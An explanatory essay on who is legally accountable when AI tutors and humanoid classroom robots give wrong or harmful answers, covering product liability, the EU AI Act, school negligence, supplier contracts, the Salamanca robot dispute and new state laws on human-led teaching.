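American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own design, as when a robot leaves the factory with a corrupted copy of its safety instructions. A design defect affects every unit, and in many states the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. For the acid robot, an alternative might be to give a fixed answer, checked by a chemist, to any question about dilution. The third kind of defect is the lack of a warning, for instance that schools should keep the robot away from laboratory benches.

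Courts developed these rules for objects, and have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, the family normally has to prove that the company was careless, without ever having seen its test results. A robot is plainly an object, so its supplier would find it harder to argue that it provides a service than the supplier of a tutoring app would. The robot's supplier can still argue that the defect is in what the robot said, and that information is not a product.

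European and American courts have both accepted that argument for print. An Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product. In 1991 an American appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. But the judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was designed for.

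A robot that tells a boy to pour water into acid falls between the encyclopedia and the chart, but seems closer to the chart. The supplier designed it to answer his particular question on the spot, and he has reason to act on the answer as he would on an instrument reading.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of the question by treating software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or over the internet. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after sale. A supplier also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to provide a safety update. If the model made the robot defective,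 the injured person may be able to claim against the model's developer as the maker of a component. England's standards do not reach as far up the supply chain.

But the directive's preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the term "product". Courts will have to decide whether a sentence that software composes for one listener is information or part of how the software operates. The directive does not apply in England, where it is unsettled whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software sold by itself.

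### The American suits over chatbots and minors

American courts are facing similar questions in suits over general chatbots. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked at length with a chatbot modelled on a television character, died by suicide. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she claimed both strict liability and negligent design. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The judge let the product claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it, which is much the same distinction that the judges made in the mushroom case.

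No jury tested that line in her case because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several others. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. Another possible defence has weakened. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for what their users post, but Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots.

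Eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more that week, one of them over the death of a fifteen-year-old. Texas then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). These allegations concern a chatbot for the general public. A supplier that sells a tutor for twelve-year-olds would find it harder to argue that it never expected children to use its product.

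Texas relies on consumer protection law, which may suit education better than product liability does, because a state can generally act against misleading claims without proving that a child was injured. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators urged the Federal Trade Commission to use its full authority against deceptive sellers of AI toys and complained that sellers often claim educational benefits without evidence.

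### What suppliers can say in reply

A supplier's most natural defence is that the school changed the product. If a teacher uploaded a worksheet with the acid and water in the wrong order and the robot repeated it, it would be odd to hold only the supplier accountable. But the supplier decided what teachers could change, and could have locked the safety rules or checked uploaded material against them. Errors in a tutor that a school has configured may also have other causes. Researchers at the University of Wollongong built a screen-based tutor for a criminal law course in which educators supplied the questions, model answers and prompts, and it still made errors over five test cycles.

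This defence is fairly weak under EU law. A school that alters a robot enough to create a new hazard may take on the maker's liability, but using the settings provided would rarely do that. If a defect and a school's mistake together injure a student, the supplier still owes the student full compensation and has to recover the school's share separately. The supplier and the school can agree by contract how to divide the cost.

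Suppliers can also say, correctly, that they cannot guarantee every sentence. Suppose a supplier asks its robot *n* test questions and gets no dangerous replies. The highest error rate *p* that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a supplier tests its robot with 3,000 questions and gets no dangerous replies, it can conclude only that the rate of dangerous replies is probably below 1 in 1,000 for similar questions. Even at a rate of one in a million, 2,000 schools that each heard 500 replies a day would together hear about one dangerous reply a day. England's standards call for "sufficient" testing but don't specify how much is sufficient.

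The law doesn't entitle people to expect a robot that never errs, but it probably does entitle them to expect one that handles the obvious dangers of a chemistry lesson, since a supplier can list those in an afternoon. Supporters of strict liability would make the supplier pay even for the rare failure that no reasonable test would have caught, because the supplier can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers. But small suppliers might then leave the market, or make their robots so cautious that they are of little use for teaching.

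The strongest objection to this view is that many wrong answers cause no harm that a court would recognise. The burned boy has a clear injury. The girl in the distress case might have a claim under the EU directive, which covers medically recognised psychological damage, but she was already unhappy and would have to show that the robot's reply caused the damage. The girl who lost marks for a wrong explanation of the seasons has suffered no damage that the directive covers. If the robot gave the same explanation in 2,000 schools, thousands of students might learn it without any of them having a case.

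The supplier is still the only party that could correct the mistake everywhere and tell all the schools about it. The Department for Education expects suppliers to run a formal complaints procedure for safety issues, but a mistake about the seasons is unlikely to count as one. If the company did nothing, the girl's parents would have to go back to the school that bought the robot.

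## The view that the school must answer

The parents of the girl who lost marks over the seasons have no contract with the supplier and may not know its name, but they do know the school. The school chose the robot, decided which classes would use it, and was the only party that could have kept it away from all the school's students. The law also requires most children to attend school, so a family that distrusts the robot cannot easily go elsewhere.

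The school also controls most of what a supervising teacher needs. A head teacher can give her an afternoon to test the robot, put a second adult in the chemistry room, or keep robots out of practicals altogether. If the teacher in the acid case had thirty students and no technician, the school had decided that, and she could do little about it during the lesson. Holding the school accountable gives the people who set the timetable a reason to allow for proper supervision.

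Parents can also put pressure on a school in ways that rarely work on a company. A district in Salamanca, New York, paused its plan for a humanoid robot teacher after state officials, teachers and residents raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher* (2026). Schools also tend to outlast their suppliers. The Los Angeles school district launched a screen-based chatbot called Ed in March 2024, according to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024). It had spent nearly $3 million on Ed when it shelved the chatbot three months later, after AllHere, the company that made it, laid off more than half its staff. A parent with a complaint about Ed could still have gone to the district, but might have struggled to find anyone at AllHere to deal with it.

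### What England requires

English schools already have safeguarding duties that cover some of what a robot might say. The main source is the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), which the department has reissued almost every year since. The 2026 edition came into force on 1 September. In *Thursday 12th February 2026*, a written statement to Parliament, the education secretary, Phillipson (2026), said that all schools and colleges "must have regard to" the guidance. In English law, this means they must take it seriously and need a good reason to depart from it. The department's product standards for suppliers do not have this legal force.

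Several of the changes concern filtering and monitoring, the systems that block harmful content on a school's network and track what students do there. Browne Jacobson's *KCSiE 2026*, a law firm's briefing, explains that governing bodies, which previously had to review these systems regularly, must now make sure they are reviewed at least once every academic year. The senior leader responsible for filtering and monitoring must carry out the review, with help from the safeguarding lead and IT staff. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), published by a British online safety charity, the review should include checks on all internet-connected devices in all relevant locations, and the school should record these checks. SWGfL concludes that schools can no longer leave the job entirely to technicians or an outside company.

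This partly answers Kiener's worry that AI makes too many people responsible for all of them to be held to account, because parents can ask the school which senior leader has the job. But the job fits a generative robot poorly. The robot is an internet-connected device, so the yearly check ought to include it. School filters mostly work on web pages and searches, whereas a robot normally exchanges encrypted data with its supplier's servers. The filter can allow or block the connection, but it usually can't read the reply. The senior leader would have to test the robot by talking to it, and a check in October wouldn't cover a model the supplier installed in January.

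The guidance is most useful in the distress case. SWGfL reports that the 2026 edition lists harmful interactions with chatbots that simulate people as an online risk to children, and that safeguarding leads must understand the school's filtering and monitoring. The guidance is little help with plain mistakes like the one in the seasons case.

### When a tutor is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Under the Act, a school that uses an AI tutor is a "deployer" and the supplier is a "provider". The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the educational uses that count as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

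It is hard to say whether an AI tutor evaluates learning outcomes. A good tutor judges a student's answer before choosing what to say next, and the Act's wording includes evaluations that steer a student's learning. A literal reading would therefore make most AI tutors high-risk. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, would count only evaluations that feed into a grade, qualification or similar decision about the student's future.

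| What the school uses the tutor for | Position under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Hints, practice and feedback during learning | Not high-risk |
| Reports that the teacher uses when setting grades | High-risk |
| Recommending a beginner or advanced class to the school | High-risk |
| Watching for cheating during an exam | High-risk |
| Inferring students' emotions | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |

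Commission guidelines do not bind the courts, and a judge might prefer the literal reading. The draft is also not entirely consistent, because the Commission lists steering a student towards remedial or more advanced material as one use of an evaluation but excludes adaptive systems that adjust difficulty to the student's performance.

Classification depends on the supplier's intended purpose for the system. The Commission says that a supplier cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by requiring human involvement, so a teacher's involvement would not change the classification. The robot's body makes little difference either. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, limited that category to systems meant to prevent or reduce danger. Under the regulation, building AI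 into a regulated product does not by itself give the AI a safety function.

A school could, however, take on much heavier duties through a decision about marking, which few head teachers would expect. If a supplier sells a robot for practice only and a school starts using its reports to set grades, the school has given the robot a high-risk purpose. It may then legally become the robot's provider, with the duties that normally fall on the supplier. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* covers the rules on when a deployer becomes a provider.

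If a tutor counts as high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires the supplier to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The design must also enable these people to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it, even when it is wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the school's own duties. The school must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six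 months. It must inform teachers before using the system in their workplace, and students if the system helps make decisions about them. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU's register.

These duties are fairer to teachers than Oklahoma's rules, because schools must give teachers training and support along with responsibility. But they do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A state school that starts using a grading robot in autumn 2027 might therefore have almost three years before Article 26 applies to it.

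The ban on inferring emotions has been in force since February 2025, and schools must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI. Before the amendments, they had to ensure that staff were AI-literate, but lawmakers decided this was too great a burden, particularly for smaller organisations.

The robot doesn't set a grade in any of the three invented cases. On the Commission's reading, a school would have no duties under Article 26 in any of them, even in 2030. Lawmakers classified educational AI mainly by its power over a student's future, so a robot that proposes a grade is high-risk, but one that tells a boy how to dilute acid is not.

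### What a student could claim

A student who wants compensation from a school would usually have to sue in negligence. The student must show that the school owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable school would have, and that this caused an injury the law recognises. English and American courts readily accept that schools owe a duty to protect students in their charge from physical harm, so most of the argument would be about the other two points.

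The burned boy's claim would probably concern supervision more than the robot's words. In a 1935 case about a student hurt in a gunpowder experiment, the California Supreme Court suggested that a chemistry teacher should instruct students in handling dangerous ingredients and not merely hand them a textbook. A school that relies on a robot's improvised instructions should arguably supervise more closely than one that relies on a textbook, because a chemist has at least read the textbook. The boy would have a good case if the school knew that such robots make mistakes and still let him use one beside concentrated acid with no adult close enough to hear it.

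An English school might still be liable when the supplier was at fault. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a ten-year-old in Essex who suffered severe brain damage during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. It ruled that the education authority's duty was non-delegable, so the authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless, even if it had chosen the contractor with care.

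It is less certain that this would apply to a robot. In 1959 the House of Lords decided that an employer was not liable when a chip from a badly made tool flew into a worker's eye, because the employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed the rule for employees ten years later, but not for students. So a court would have to decide whether the school's robot was more like a swimming teacher or a tool. The robot seems closer to the swimming teacher when the school uses it to teach, but the school would point out that it had bought a machine and that its own teacher was in the room.

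In the United States the boy's case might not reach trial, because many public schools have some immunity from lawsuits, which varies by state. Texas allows few negligence claims against school districts except those over motor vehicle accidents. California makes districts liable for their employees' negligence but protects many discretionary policy decisions. A California court might therefore hear a claim that nobody was watching the bench, but not one that the district should never have bought the robot. This is a problem for supporters of this view, whose case rests largely on the decision to buy.

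The girl in the seasons case would have even less chance. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man sued because he had graduated from high school with the reading ability of a ten-year-old. A California appeal court would not let the claim proceed. The judges said that experts disagree too much about teaching methods for a court to define careful teaching, and that many things besides teaching, including a child's home and temperament, affect whether he learns to read. They also feared that public schools could not bear the cost of similar claims.

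Since then, American courts have almost always rejected such "educational malpractice" claims. New York's highest court even overturned an award to a man whose intelligence a school psychologist had misjudged, and who had therefore spent most of his schooling in classes for children with intellectual disabilities.

The judges' point about teaching methods is weaker when a robot states a plain falsehood, because no theory of education justifies teaching that summer comes when the Earth moves closer to the sun. But the girl would still have to prove that she lost the marks because of the robot and not because of something she half remembered from a video. She would also have to persuade a court that losing a few marks is an injury.

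English courts are slightly more open to claims about education. In 2000 the House of Lords ruled that a council could be liable for its psychologist's failure to identify a student's dyslexia. One judge also asked why there should be no liability if a teacher carelessly taught the wrong exam syllabus and provable financial loss followed. But the girl has no financial loss, so this would not help her.

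In the distress case, much would depend on what the school knew. Maryland's highest court ruled in 1991 that school counsellors who learn that a student may be suicidal have a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent the suicide. The counsellors in that case had heard from the girl's friends, whereas the girl in the distress case told only a robot. If courts decided that a school knows whatever students tell its robot, schools would have a strong reason to buy robots that alert staff and to make sure somebody responds to the alerts. If courts decided the opposite, a school might reduce its legal risk by not monitoring what students tell the robot.

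### Who pays under the contract

The supplier usually writes the contract that sets how it and the school share the risk. Terms of use for AI products commonly warn that answers may be wrong and make the customer responsible for checking them. The supplier may also offer the product "as is", which means it does not promise accuracy or fitness for any particular purpose. Many contracts cap what the supplier will pay, often at a year's fees. Some contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. A school would want the supplier to cover claims caused by a faulty product, but standard terms may instead require the school to cover claims arising from how it used the product.

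Suppose an American school pays $6,000 a year for a robot, the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, and the burned boy wins $50,000 from the school. The school can recover at most $6,000 from the supplier, and the school or its insurer must pay the other $44,000. If he sued the supplier instead and the school had signed a broad indemnity, the school might have to pay the whole amount.

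The boy did not sign the contract, so these terms would not normally limit his claim. In England, a company cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude its liability for injuring somebody through negligence. The contract mainly decides which organisation pays in the end. Even a generous indemnity is worth little if the supplier goes out of business, so a school would be wise to ask what insurance the supplier carries.

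Salko (2026) wrote *AI Liability Risks for Educational Institutions* for United Educators, which insures American schools and universities. She suggests that institutions work with lawyers on insurance and indemnity clauses, and that contracts settle who owns the data, whether the supplier may train AI on it and when the supplier must delete it. She also asks whether institutions document their reviews of course material well enough to show reasonable care. A school using a robot might keep a list of the questions staff asked it before the first lesson. That seems sensible, though the list helps only if the robot's answers were good or the school acted on the bad ones.

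### What Altus took on

Altus Schools, a chain of charter schools in San Diego, shows how much a buyer can change what a robot says. *A Charter School Spent $500,000 on AI-Powered Humanoid Robots* (McWhinney, 2026), a report for Voice of San Diego, describes the chain's purchase of two Ameca robots, which use ChatGPT. Engineered Arts, the firm that designed them, had restricted their ability to imitate people because it saw imitation as a possible "gateway into inappropriate content". At Altus's request, the firm changed the instructions so that the robot could speak as Tupac Shakur or Bill Clinton. When speaking as Clinton, it was told to be cagey about the Monica Lewinsky affair. Some rappers and criminals remained off limits.

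A school that asks a supplier to relax a cautious default can't fairly say that it had to take whatever the supplier gave it. Engineered Arts had noticed a risk and set such a default, which Altus asked it to relax. If the robot had said something lewd to a middle-school student while playing Clinton, Altus would have had to explain why it wanted the change. Engineered Arts would also have had to explain why it agreed, since it knew the risk and could have refused. One of its engineers set out the new limits in an email, so there is a record of what the two organisations agreed.

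Altus also decided what the robots were for. Cathryn Rambo, its dean of academic studies, told families that the robot could take on four personas, including a career planner and a "wellness coach" called Remi. Salko asks institutions to make clear that AI tools are not mental health counselling and to give students a counsellor's contact details. Altus says it has no plan to replace counsellors and sees Remi as a source of tips for students who are anxious about exams. Rambo said that if a student was upset about an argument with a parent, staff would never put them in front of a robot. That rule is reasonable for students who are visibly upset, but it would not have applied to the girl in the distress case, who had sat down to revise.

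McWhinney watched two students interview the robot, which was playing Nikola Tesla. It interrupted them and spoke so fast that they asked it to repeat its introduction three times. Rambo, who had not tried that lesson before, admitted it was "clunky". She ended by reminding the students to always fact-check what the robot told them. This is good advice, but, rather like a supplier's disclaimer, it leaves much of the checking to children who are there because they don't yet know the subject.

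Altus has taken some precautions. Students are never alone with the robots, and according to Rambo the robots record no data and keep no memory of a conversation once it ends. This is good for privacy, but if a parent complained, the school would have to rely on what the people in the room remembered. Rambo also said that in the first six weeks staff did not know what Ameca could do, and that they still didn't know everything it could do. That was an honest admission about a pilot, but a school with a duty of care should probably learn more about a robot's limits before students use it.

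### Schools that cannot judge what they buy

Altus could spend half a million dollars, and its supplier rewrote the robot's instructions on request. A primary school with 120 students and no IT staff will probably get the standard product on the standard terms. It can't inspect the language model, may not understand the supplier's test results, and has no lawyer to argue about the indemnity. Holding such a school accountable for everything the robot says could make it a moral crumple zone, much as Elish's argument predicts for the teacher.

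Large districts also make mistakes. Los Angeles had far more money and staff than a village school when it bought Ed. The Markup reports that San Diego school board members were apparently unaware that their district had bought an AI grading tool. Parents will struggle to hold a board accountable for a purchase it doesn't know about.

The usual reply is that schools should buy together. Under the formula for suppliers' tests, a school that asks its robot 100 questions and gets no dangerous replies can conclude only that such replies are probably rarer than about 3 in 100. If sixty schools using the same version of the robot each asked 50 different questions and pooled the 3,000 answers, they could bring that figure down to 1 in 1,000. They could also negotiate one contract, with a higher cap on the supplier's liability and a right to be told before the language model changes. They would have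 more bargaining power than one small school because the supplier would lose more business if they left.

States can help too. According to FutureEd, Maryland's S.B. 720, the Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act, requires every district to designate an AI coordinator and adopt a policy in line with state guidance. The law supports evaluating and certifying AI tools, ties procurement to the state's guidance, and provides paid training for staff who then train their colleagues. Idaho has told its education department to include procurement safeguards in a state framework. A bill in West Virginia would automatically apply the state's model policies to any district that has no compliant policy of its own by July 2027, which might suit districts that have nobody to write one.

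These measures would give small schools better advice, but they might also make it less clear who is accountable for a bad purchase. In a small district, the coordinator may be a teacher who has been given the role but no extra time for it. If a certified robot injures a student, the school can say that it relied on the certificate, and the state can say that it certified an earlier version, or certified the robot only for vocabulary practice, not for chemistry. A fair division would probably hold the certifier accountable for its tests and the school accountable for uses that the tests did not cover.

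Even a very small school can judge some things without expert help, such as whether an adult will be within earshot and whether the robot should be used near concentrated acid. It seems fair to hold the school accountable for those decisions. A school that doesn't have the staff to supervise a robot, or can't get acceptable terms from the supplier, can decide not to buy one.

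## Whether a machine may take the teacher's place

Some people would not let schools decide whether a machine may take the teacher's place. They think people have to do the teaching, and that no division of duties between teacher, supplier and school makes up for giving that role to a machine. Others would let AI lead academic lessons while adults motivate and supervise the students.

Keeping machines out of teaching would make accountability simpler. If a teacher gave a girl the wrong explanation of what causes summer, her parents would know whom to ask. But people make this mistake too. In the 1980s, film-makers asked 23 students, staff and alumni at a Harvard graduation to explain either the seasons or the phases of the moon, and 21 got it wrong. Opponents of robot teachers mostly object on grounds other than accuracy, as they did in a dispute in western New York in the summer of 2026.

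### The Salamanca case

The Salamanca City Central School District has about 1,300 students and lies on the Seneca Nation's reservation. In June 2026 its board agreed to buy a humanoid robot, Sally, from Realbotix. The purchase included an on-screen avatar of the robot that students could use on their laptops. Manno (2026), in *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid*, reports that the district paid $57,590 and that the company's list price for this type of robot starts at $95,000. The district described a pilot with a small group of students, but MeriTalk SLG reports that Realbotix announced plans to reach about 500 that autumn.

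Sally, a robot with silicone skin and long brown hair, was meant for the high school's AI and robotics courses. It would stay seated but move its face and upper body. When a student gave it an identification code, it would resume their conversation from the day before. It could also prompt a teacher who had lost her place in a lesson. The avatar would help with homework after school, comment on photographs of students' work and translate into more than 100 languages.

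Salamanca City Central School District described its safeguards in *Preparing Students for Tomorrow While Keeping Learning at the Center*. The robot would have only the information the district had loaded into it and would answer "I don't know" to anything else. It would not record audio or video or collect personally identifiable information. The district also called the pilot "fundamentally different" from ChatGPT and other large language models.

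That last claim is hard to believe. Andrew Kiguel, the chief executive of Realbotix, told Manno that students could ask the avatar to generate lessons on topics that interested them. In a demonstration, he told it that he was being bullied and wanted revenge, and it replied sympathetically and referred him to a trusted adult. A system that can do this almost certainly contains a language model, even if the model runs on a computer in the school. Approved material probably makes such a model make up less, as it seemed to for Teachy Mini, but the model can still misstate what the material says.

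The privacy claims are also hard to reconcile with Kiguel's account, since a robot can't recall yesterday's conversation unless something has stored it. *An Upstate New York school district bought a $60K robot teacher* (Marcelo, 2026) reports that Realbotix later said any information linked to a student would stay encrypted and under the district's control, which is a weaker promise than collecting none.

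Mark Beehler, the superintendent, argued that students find ways around bans and that schools should teach them to use technology properly. He said most of his students had to travel an hour or two to see new technology. He insisted that a robot could not possibly replace a human in a school. The local state senator, George Borrello, thought the project could offer tutoring to families who couldn't afford it.

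Others in the town disagreed. Sierra Abrams, a parent, told Manno that bringing AI into the schools of a community that already had environmental problems contradicted "everything we believe". Joplin Ficek, who had graduated from the high school two years earlier, told Marcelo that the district should hire more people instead. On 23 July the New York State United Teachers union (NYSUT, 2026) objected to robots in classrooms and to the company that made this one.

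The state's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, wrote to Beehler the next day. Her staff had met with the district that week, and the district had assured them that the robot would not deliver instruction. Rosa pointed out that a recent presentation to the board had called it a "tutoring platform". She also raised concerns about privacy and the effect a humanoid robot might have in a high school classroom. Within hours the district put the project on hold. Manno (2026), in *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny*, reports that the district wanted to work out stronger privacy agreements with the state and consult the community.

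Rosa identified the main weakness in the district's defence. Most people would say that a robot that guides a student through a problem step by step is teaching, whatever the district calls it.

Beehler was still defending the purchase four days after the pause. Kiguel said he wanted the programme to be "strongly supported by teachers", according to The Next Web's *New York school pauses humanoid robot ‘Sally’ after state and union pushback*. In late August, Norden's *What an abandoned plan for a robot TA means for AI* (2026) still described the plan as paused, despite the word "abandoned" in its headline.

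### Objections to the maker and objections to robots

Much of the anger was about Realbotix, which used to be called Tokens.com and helped customers rent "digital land" with cryptocurrency. In 2024 it acquired the parent company of the sex-doll maker RealDoll. Realbotix replied that its education business shared no staff, premises or products with the doll maker, that Sally was newly built for schools, and that it was arranging to separate the ownership too. This history would not matter if the district had bought a similar robot from another company, but it bears on how carefully the district chose, because Realbotix was new to classrooms and the deal began when a former colleague of Beehler's met an investor at a dinner.

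Other objections would apply equally to a tutor on a screen. In its *Letter to Commissioner Betty A. Rosa* (2026), NYSUT asked who had checked that no data left the building and what would happen if a struggling student didn't use one of the words that trigger an alert. A careful school could settle most of these questions in a contract and test the answers. The union complained that the district's pause was only about privacy agreements, which "was never the whole problem".

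The union also objected that students need adults who know them. Teachers notice when a student is struggling, and the union feared that a lonely teenager might grow attached to a machine built to resemble a person. (There is separate evidence on how children respond to robots.) Neither a contract nor a better supplier could meet the union's objection. But the union doesn't want AI kept out of schools. It wants students to build, program and question AI, and in May NYSUT had accepted AI in lessons as long as educators led and supervised its use.

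The letter's argument that the district could have hired a human teaching assistant for the price of the robot is weaker. Including the software subscription of nearly $2,000 a year, the robot would cost about $13,500 a year over five years, before repairs. An assistant working six hours every school day at the local minimum wage would cost more than that, so the robot's five-year cost would have paid for one for just under four years. The assistant might still have been the better purchase.

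The union also asked who would be accountable if Sally told a student something wrong: "the district, the company, or the robot?" It left out the teacher, whom Oklahoma's legislators would probably have put first. The omission is consistent with the union's wider position, since it doesn't want the robot in the classroom and so has no reason to let its members answer for what the robot says.

### What the new laws forbid

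As the union pointed out, no law prevented Salamanca from doing this. Legislators in three states have tried to ensure that humans do the teaching, but their measures differ more than the headlines suggest.

California's AB 2148 passed both houses with no votes against, and the governor signed it on 30 June 2026. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026), defines a public school employee, and a contractor performing services in a public school, as a natural person, meaning a human being. This does less than EdSource reported, which was that the bill would ensure that humans and not AI taught the state's students. A robot that a school owns is equipment, not an employee or contractor, so the school could apparently still use it to teach, and Altus Schools can keep its two Ameca robots in San Diego.

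The clause on contractors is odd because most school suppliers are companies, which are not natural persons. Legislators presumably meant the individuals who do the work, but a supplier that sells AI tutoring as a service might still want a lawyer's opinion.

An earlier version of the bill would have helped teachers more. California Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026) analyses the March version, which would have protected teachers who refused to use educational technology and required products that they could easily switch off. Oklahoma's act does not expressly give teachers this authority to refuse. But the March wording was so broad that the committee warned it might let teachers turn off security cameras, and an association of small schools objected that staff could refuse to use the systems for grades and attendance. Legislators dropped the whole provision. A right to switch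 off only AI tutors would have avoided most of these problems.

Idaho's S.B. 1227 requires the state education department to write a framework ensuring that no generative AI "replaces or eliminates a human teacher" (Idaho Legislature, *Generative artificial intelligence in education framework*, 2026). That clause does not appear in the bill as first introduced (Idaho Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1227*, 2026). The House amended the bill before passing it by 62 votes to 6 (Idaho Legislature, *S1227aaH*).

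It is unclear when AI "replaces" a teacher. If a physics teacher leaves, nobody applies for her job, and the school gives her class an AI tutor, the school could say that the vacancy came first. The clause also covers only generative AI, so software that chooses among exercises written by people probably falls outside it. Idaho Education News' *The genie's out of the bottle* quotes the bill's Senate sponsor, Kevin Cook, as saying "We didn't tie down the bill", so such questions are left to the department.

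New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10671* (2026), introduced five days after Salamanca's pause, would require every school district and charter school to adopt a policy that bars AI-enabled humanoid robots from teaching, tutoring or grading. Shelley Mayer, one of the senators who introduced it, said that humanoid robots could foster inappropriate emotional attachments, according to Rye Record's *Bot Out*. New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the education law, in relation to humanoid robots* (2026), or A11693, has the same text. Both titles mention AI avatars, but neither bill contains a rule about them, so the bills would not stop Sally's avatar from tutoring on a laptop.

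A11662, or New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the education law, in relation to human-led instruction* (2026), goes much further. It would stop public and private schools from buying or using humanoid robots in instructional settings. It makes exceptions for courses in subjects such as robotics and computer science, for demonstrations and research, and for maintenance, but even then the robot may not instruct. Salamanca's students could take Sally apart in their robotics course, but they could not ask it to explain an Arduino circuit board, which was Beehler's example of its purpose.

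A11662 would also ban any AI system from acting as the primary instructor, and would allow AI only as a supplement under a certified educator's direct supervision. That seems to rule out AI help with homework at night. Another clause would bar schools from keeping students' conversations after a session.

The bills also define a humanoid robot differently. Under S10671, a robot counts if it is designed or marketed to simulate a human voice or social interaction, so a small talking desktop robot like Teachy Mini would count. Under A11662, the robot must physically resemble a human, so a supplier could probably avoid its ban by selling the same language model in an owl-shaped robot, although the rule about primary instructors would still apply.

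| Measure | What it forbids | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2148 | Employees and contractors in public schools who are not human | AI tutors and robots that a school uses as equipment | Signed 30 June 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Idaho S.B. 1227 | Generative AI that replaces or eliminates a teacher, by way of a state framework | AI tutors alongside a teacher | In force since 1 July 2026 |
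| New York S10671 and A11693 | Humanoid robots that teach, tutor or grade in public and charter schools | Avatars and other tutors on screens | Last recorded in committee: Senate Rules (July 2026) and Assembly Education (September 2026) |
| New York A11662 | Humanoid robots in instructional roles, and any AI as primary instructor, in private schools too | Robots as objects of study; AI as a supplement under direct supervision | Last recorded in committee: Assembly Education (July 2026) |

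Any of the New York bills not passed by the end of 2026 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A fourth New York bill, S9051-B, might matter more than these. It passed both houses and was awaiting the governor's signature in late July. The law firm Fox Rothschild explains that the bill would stop AI companions from implying to anyone under 18 that they hold a position of authority or have a personal or professional relationship with the user. A robot tutor could hardly avoid implying this, but it is unclear whether a tutor counts as a companion.

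### Schools where software leads the lessons

The best-known example of the opposite approach is Alpha School, a chain of private schools that began in Austin, Texas. Its students spend about two hours a day on academic subjects with adaptive software, which chooses each exercise based on how the student did on the previous ones. They spend the rest of the day on projects and practical skills. The adults, known as guides, set goals with students and encourage them but do not normally give academic lessons.

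Supporters of this model point out that a teacher with thirty students has to aim somewhere near the middle, so some students are bored and others are lost. Software can give each student work at the right level and keep her there until she has mastered it. The guide has no lessons to plan and little to mark, and can spend the time finding out why a student has given up. Supporters agree with the union that students need caring adults, and think schools waste those adults' time by having them explain topics such as fractions.

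The California Federation of Teachers told the Assembly committee that technology had "replaced every single teacher" at Alpha's two schools in the state, and wanted a law to keep Alpha's model out of public schools. AB 2148 may not keep it out. Alpha's guides are natural persons, so a public school that copied the model would comply, though it would still have to satisfy California's separate rules on teaching credentials. New York's A11662 addresses the model directly, because compliance depends on who the primary instructor is.

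Guides watch the students, but it is less clear who checks the software. A guide can see each student's progress but need not know the subject. In the seasons case, a guide might see only that the girl had finished the unit. In a chemistry practical, a guide who knew no chemistry could not protect students from the software's mistakes. Checking the content then falls to whoever built or chose the software, so an AI-led school depends on its supplier even more than an ordinary school does.

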